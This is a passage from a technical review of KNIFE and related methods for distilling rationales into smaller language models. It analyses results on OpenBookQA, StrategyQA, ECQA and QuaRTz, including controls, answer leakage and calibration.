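The score on OpenBookQA depended heavily on the number of rationales per question. Training on answers alone gave 60.2%. With one rationale per question the score fell to 50.0%, but with 30 it rose to 67.0%, and 50 gave no further improvement. The drop with one rationale resembles the poor rationale-first scores in the KNIFE experiments, which also used one rationale per question. Chan and colleagues attribute those scores to a conflict between writing rationales and predicting answers. If that conflict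 were unavoidable, adding more rationales should not have raised the score above that of answer-only training. A shortage of examples may be the better explanation, although a single rationale per question raised the score on CommonsenseQA, another multiple-choice dataset, from 63.0% to 68.2%.

The seven-point gain is about twice KNIFE's on the same dataset, but the two are hard to compare. OPT-1.3B is larger than either T5 model, and the student can learn things from GPT-3's rationales that a short human explanation doesn't contain. The student also has to generate a rationale for every new question, while KNIFE's student only scores the answer options.

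In *SCOTT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues were more concerned with whether a student's written reasoning determines its answer. They generated rationales with GPT-NeoX, adjusting its word choice to favour words that became more likely when the model was given the correct answer instead of a wrong one. They also generated rationales for wrong answers and trained the student to give the corresponding wrong answer when it received one, which it could not learn to do if it ignored the rationale.

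They measured success by how much a student's rationale helped another model predict the student's answer. On StrategyQA, this gain was 3.4 points for a student trained on human rationales and 29.4 for one trained with both techniques. Accuracy was slightly lower with both techniques, at 60.8% compared with 63.6%. This student was a T5 with 3 billion parameters, yet it was no more accurate than KNIFE's T5-Base student, which scored 61.92% with GPT-NeoX's rationales. With its extra size and computation, it does produce an explanation that a person can read and, if necessary, correct, which KNIFE's student does not.

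*PINTO* uses GPT-NeoX to write a rationale for each option and a T5-Base model to read them all and pick an answer. During training, the researchers sometimes hid the rationales or replaced some of their words at random, and taught T5-Base to be less confident in those cases. The system scored 58.85 on OpenBookQA and 60.87 on StrategyQA. KNIFE's T5-Base student scored higher on OpenBookQA and about the same on StrategyQA, without needing a 20-billion-parameter model for every new question.

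### Extra text for the teacher in later work

*GrayKD*, which Lim, Kim and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, keeps KNIFE's basic arrangement, in which the teacher receives rationales but the student does not. The teacher and student are the same model, SmolLM2, with 360 million parameters. In teacher mode, extra components with about 250 million parameters encode rationales from GPT-4o-mini and feed them into the model through cross-attention. In student mode, the model runs without these components and learns to match the output probabilities of teacher mode.

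GrayKD has no bottleneck like KNIFE's and probably doesn't need one, because its student matches the teacher's outputs, and KNIFE (Out) worked equally well with and without a bottleneck. Matching probabilities also removes the need for projection layers between hidden states of different sizes, but the teacher and student must then divide text into the same tokens, which sharing one model guarantees.

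Lim and colleagues tested GrayKD on instruction following using ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a response's wording matches a reference answer. With three rationales per example, GrayKD averaged 27.64 over five benchmarks, against 21.03 for standard finetuning and 26.44 for the best rival distillation method. These scores can't be compared with KNIFE's accuracies. The gain over standard finetuning also includes the benefit of training on GPT-4o-mini's answers as well as its rationales.

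In a separate test that is more informative about the rationales, Lim and colleagues gave the teacher the same rationale three times instead of three different ones, and the average fell from 27.64 to 26.50. Together with the OpenBookQA results of Li and colleagues, this suggests that one rationale per question may be too few. KNIFE's teacher could read a different rationale each time a question comes up in training, which would make it harder for the student to memorise the states that go with any one of them.

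## What the rationales contribute

Chan and colleagues attribute KNIFE's higher scores to what the rationales collectively teach about the task, which they call "general reasoning knowledge" in the workshop version. In their view, the student learns from the teacher's states what holds across many questions and applies it to new ones.

A student that doesn't see the rationale can still learn only what can be predicted from the question. For the fog question, it benefits only if it can infer from the question that condensation matters. T5 may have learned this from general text, or other training questions may have had similar rationales. In OpenBookQA, each science fact underlies about 4.5 questions on average, so the student has some chance to learn which facts go with which questions.

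### Random and mismatched rationales

Chan and colleagues trained T5-Base with two kinds of bad rationale to test whether the content of the rationales matters. In one control, they replaced every token in each rationale with a random token. In the other, they shuffled the rationales among the questions, so the fog question might come with a fact about magnets. The table gives accuracy in percent, with OpenBookQA before the slash and StrategyQA after it. Standard finetuning scored 57.93 / 59.05.

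| Model | Random tokens | Swapped rationales | Human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 57.73 / 55.31 | 56.40 / 56.05 | 73.80 / 66.20 |
| KNIFE (In) | 57.47 / 56.65 | 57.73 / 56.65 | 60.00 / 61.39 |
| KNIFE (Out) | 58.67 / 54.31 | 58.87 / 57.11 | 62.27 / 59.05 |
| KNIFE (In+Out) | 58.87 / 55.44 | 59.07 / 56.91 | 61.53 / 60.45 |

The students with proper rationales beat the controls in all twelve comparisons, by 1.9 to 5.0 points. Most of these gaps are small enough that a different set of test questions could change them, but their consistent direction is decent evidence that the rationales' content matters.

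On OpenBookQA, the default KNIFE gains 3.6 points over standard finetuning. It gains only 1.1 when rationales are swapped between questions, so roughly two thirds of the improvement depends on giving each question its own rationale. Swapping keeps the same facts in the data, so it should have done little harm if the student benefited simply because the teacher was exposed to a lot of relevant science.

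The StrategyQA results are harder to interpret because every control scored below standard finetuning. KNIFE beats the controls by 3.5 to 5.0 points but standard finetuning by only 1.4, so most of its lead over the controls reflects the damage done by bad rationales. The control teachers were already poor, and a student that learns only from its teacher's states has no answer labels to correct it. Tuning may also play a part, since Chan and colleagues tried eight learning rates for standard finetuning but list only one for each teacher.

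Comparing rationales with random tokens or with another question's rationale can't show whether the teacher benefits from the explanation or just from a hint at the answer. A rationale that merely contained the correct answer would also help the teacher more than either control.

### Distillation without rationales

Copying a teacher can help a student even when the teacher has no extra information. Chan and colleagues tested this by finetuning a T5-Large teacher on questions alone and training a T5-Base student to match its hidden states. The student scored 58.27 on OpenBookQA and 60.12 on StrategyQA. When the teacher read human rationales, the student scored 60.93 and 61.12.

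On OpenBookQA, nearly all of the three-point gain over standard finetuning therefore came from the rationales. On StrategyQA, distillation without rationales produced about half of the two-point gain. The rationales added the other point, which is smaller than the variation between training runs. The student without rationales also outscored its teacher, T5-Large, which reached only 57.58 on StrategyQA, so copying a teacher's states can change the score for reasons unrelated to explanations.

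The advantage on OpenBookQA also depends on matching both sets of states. When the student matched only decoder states, it scored 55.60 with or without rationales. When it matched only encoder states, it scored 31.87 without rationales and 31.13 with them, although its untrained decoder probably hid any benefit.

Chan and colleagues ran this control only with a larger teacher. With models of equal size, it would show little, because the student would start as a copy of the teacher and read the same input. Their states would already match, so the student would have nothing to learn. For such pairs, standard finetuning is effectively the control without rationales, and the random-token experiment is the more useful check on the training procedure.

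### Failures on ECQA and QuaRTz

KNIFE did not help on two other datasets, ECQA and QuaRTz. ECQA adds detailed human explanations to the five-option questions of CommonsenseQA. QuaRTz has two-option questions about how one quantity affects another, each with a statement of the relevant principle. With T5-Base, the three versions of KNIFE scored between 55.12 and 57.26 on ECQA, compared with 62.02 for standard finetuning. On QuaRTz, they scored about 68.4, compared with 68.20 for standard finetuning.

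Chan and colleagues say this did not significantly improve on standard finetuning. That is accurate for QuaRTz but understates the result on ECQA, where KNIFE lost five to seven points. Other ways of using the rationales did no better. Appending them to the question during training lowered the ECQA score to 41.02.

Ren and colleagues blame the rationales. They read examples from all four datasets and concluded that the rationales in OpenBookQA and StrategyQA provide general knowledge and logically sufficient reasoning to reach the answer, while those in ECQA and QuaRTz mostly rephrase the question and answer. For example, one ECQA question is about what a person might see at the scene of a brutal killing, and the answer is "bloody mess". The rationale defines a bloody mess as something covered or stained with blood, then repeats the question as a statement with the answer filled in.

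They supported this reading with a test in which T5-Base had to find the answer from the rationale alone. On ECQA it scored 97.69%, compared with 20% for guessing. On e-SNLI, the dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 96.03%, compared with 33% for guessing. On OpenBookQA it scored 58.53%, compared with 25%. They left out StrategyQA and QuaRTz because a rationale in those datasets could accompany either of two opposite answers.

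The OpenBookQA score is lower, but about the same as the 57.93% that T5-Base reached from the question without the rationale. Some of the OpenBookQA score probably comes from patterns in the answer options, which alone are enough to score well above guessing. Even so, the result suggests that OpenBookQA's rationales also contain some clues to the answer.

### Leaked answers and useful information

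The rationale-only test measures answer leakage. A rationale that leaks the answer can still be informative, because it can also give good reasons for that answer. Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, asked people to judge leakage and informativeness separately for 120 ECQA rationales. By majority vote, 83.3% leaked the answer and 85.8% added background knowledge that helped to answer the question.

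The judges often disagreed about leakage, but a second experiment gave a similar result. People who saw only the rationale and the options picked the correct answer in 78% of cases. Sun and colleagues also wrote rationales that only combined the question with its answer, and asked people whether these or the ECQA rationales would better explain the answer to someone without the necessary background. People preferred the ECQA rationale for 73% of questions and the restatement for 9%, so the "bloody mess" rationale is unrepresentative of the dataset as a whole.

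Research by two of KNIFE's own authors also makes the charge of uninformativeness harder to sustain. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, whose authors include Hanjie Chen and Xiang Ren, tried to measure what a rationale adds beyond the question and answer. They first turn the question and answer into a vacuous sentence b, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One model, g′, predicts the answer y from b, and another, g, predicts it from b together with the rationale r. The score is

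REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b).

If a rationale raised the probability of the answer from 0.6 to 0.9, its score would be 0.41. A rationale that only repeats b should score about zero, and one that points to a different answer should score below zero. On ECQA, the human rationales had the highest average score, ahead of the T5-Large rationales and the vacuous sentences.

This ranking only compares ECQA's rationales with each other, so it doesn't show that they are as informative as those in OpenBookQA. *RORA* (2024) criticises the measure's baseline because the vacuous sentence leaks the answer. *RORA* instead treats a rationale as a combination of leaked and non-leaked information, a distinction the rationale-only test misses.

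Leakage may explain the ECQA failure better than a lack of information does. The teacher can copy a leaked answer into the question's states, and the student may be unable to work out that answer from the question alone. The student also starts with the weights of a teacher that has learned to look for the answer in the rationale, which the student doesn't have.

Sun and colleagues observed this kind of dependence in a T5-Base model that read ECQA rationales directly. After training with all the rationales, it scored 97.79% when it had them and 31.44% when it didn't, while a model trained without them scored 57.00%. Part of the problem was that ECQA rationales always discuss the correct option first. Removing the answers from ECQA's rationales and training KNIFE again would directly test the leakage explanation.

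Leakage can't explain the QuaRTz results, because the dataset's creators designed its statements not to reveal the answer. One QuaRTz question is whether a moving object has more or less kinetic energy when it slows down. The rationale is that anything moving has kinetic energy, and the faster it moves, the more it has. Chan and colleagues call this a bad rationale because it doesn't explain why a faster object has more kinetic energy, and the answer is simply the reverse of what it states. But it is a general rule that the reader has to apply to a particular case, much like the fact about fog that they present as a good rationale.

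QuaRTz's rules also help a model that is given them as input. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, T5-Base scored 70.88% when trained and tested without the rules and 81.51% with them. Yet KNIFE's student gained almost nothing from a teacher that received the rules. On OpenBookQA, the teacher's 16-point advantage led to a 3.6-point gain for the student. How much rationales help a teacher is therefore a poor predictor of how much a student will learn from it.

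### Facts or reasoning

The two datasets on which KNIFE succeeded supply facts more clearly than reasoning. With OpenBookQA's science facts, the reader usually has to supply another fact and combine the two, as in the question about the steel spoon.

In Mihaylov and colleagues' tests, a model given the relevant science fact scored 55.8%, about five points more than models without it. Adding a second fact from the question's writer raised the score to 76.9%. In a sample of 100 training questions, 21 didn't need the science fact. One of these was about how clouds look on a rainy day (the answer is "gray"), and its science fact was that clouds produce rain. These findings contradict Chan and colleagues' claim that OpenBookQA's rationales tend to be logically sufficient.

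StrategyQA, Geva and colleagues' dataset, provides facts and reasoning steps as separate annotations. For the question of whether a monocle would suit a cyclops, the facts are that a cyclops has one eye and that a monocle helps one eye at a time. The reasoning steps are a series of smaller questions. For whether a microwave can melt a Toyota Prius battery, they are what the battery is made of, at what temperature that material melts, and whether a microwave can get that hot.

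Chan and colleagues do not specify which annotation they used as the rationale. They more likely used the facts, since these read like an explanation. If so, KNIFE's teachers on both datasets received relevant facts and had to do the reasoning themselves. The students may then have learned which facts matter for which questions. That would be useful, but less than the "meta-reasoning knowledge" named in the workshop paper's title.

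### Rationales with scrambled words

Later experiments on a different training method suggest that even real reasoning may not help by leading the model to its answer. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, gave Mistral-7B-Instruct each training question with its correct answer and had it write a rationale. They trained three small models to produce both the answer and the rationale. On OpenBookQA, GPT-2 scored 60.20% when trained on answers alone, 69.71% when it wrote the rationale before the answer, and 70.26% when it wrote the rationale afterwards.

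Wadhwa and colleagues then shuffled the words within each rationale. GPT-2 still scored 70.15% when the scrambled text came after the answer, but only 41.64% when it came before.

The choice of words did affect accuracy. GPT-2 scored 74.86% when the researchers kept only the 15 tokens that most influenced the answer. When they instead used 15 words similar in meaning to the answer, it scored 60.02%, no better than with answers alone. The useful words seem to be those that connect the question to its answer, whether or not they form an argument. Wadhwa and colleagues say that they have not fully identified the mechanism. Their sample rationales also begin by naming the correct option, but the similar words didn't help, which suggests that hinting at the answer is not enough to improve accuracy.

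KNIFE's controls do not rule this out. Swapping rationales between questions changes both the words and their order, while replacing the tokens removes the original words entirely. No control keeps each question's own rationale and scrambles its word order. If KNIFE worked equally well with scrambled rationales, its benefit would come from associations between words and not from the logic of the explanation. The result could differ from GPT-2's, because KNIFE's teacher reads the rationale, while GPT-2 had to write it.

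Wadhwa and colleagues' results also conflict with one of KNIFE's baselines. When Chan and colleagues trained T5-Base to write the human rationale after the answer, its OpenBookQA score fell from 57.93 to 53.93. The two studies used different models and rationales. Mistral's rationales averaged 36 tokens, while OpenBookQA's science facts average about nine. GPT-2's gain is another reason to doubt that the two objectives inherently conflict.

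### Accuracy and reliability

Whether rationales help also depends on the task. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-2-7B on 18 datasets, with and without rationales from GPT-3.5 placed before the answers. Rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 points on each of four mathematics datasets but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks. The researchers had kept only rationales that led to the correct answer, so obviously bad explanations probably didn't cause the losses.

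When they replaced the rationales with blank sequences of the same length, the losses disappeared, which suggests that the content caused them. They also examined 100 questions that the model got wrong only when trained with rationales. In 75 of them, the model's reasoning was illogical or missed the point, and in 23 it just repeated the problem. KNIFE's student can't make these mistakes because it doesn't write rationales. But the results suggest that its failure on ECQA may be partly due to the task as well as the rationales.

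Zhu and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is 90% confident on a set of questions but answers only 70% of them correctly, its calibration error is 0.20. Finetuning usually makes calibration worse, and rationales reduced this effect on 12 of the 18 tasks. On the five tasks with the largest improvements, the average error was 0.059 with rationales and 0.506 without them.

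Chan and colleagues measured only accuracy, although they could also have calculated calibration from the probabilities KNIFE assigns to every option. They also did not test whether the student reasons correctly, even though their case for rationales begins with the complaint that answer labels can be used to check a model's output but not its reasoning.

The student writes no explanation to inspect, so its reasoning would have to be tested indirectly. One option is to change a question so that the same fact leads to a different answer, for example by having the object speed up instead of slow down. A student that has learned to use the rule about kinetic energy should change its answer, but one that has only learned to associate certain words might not.
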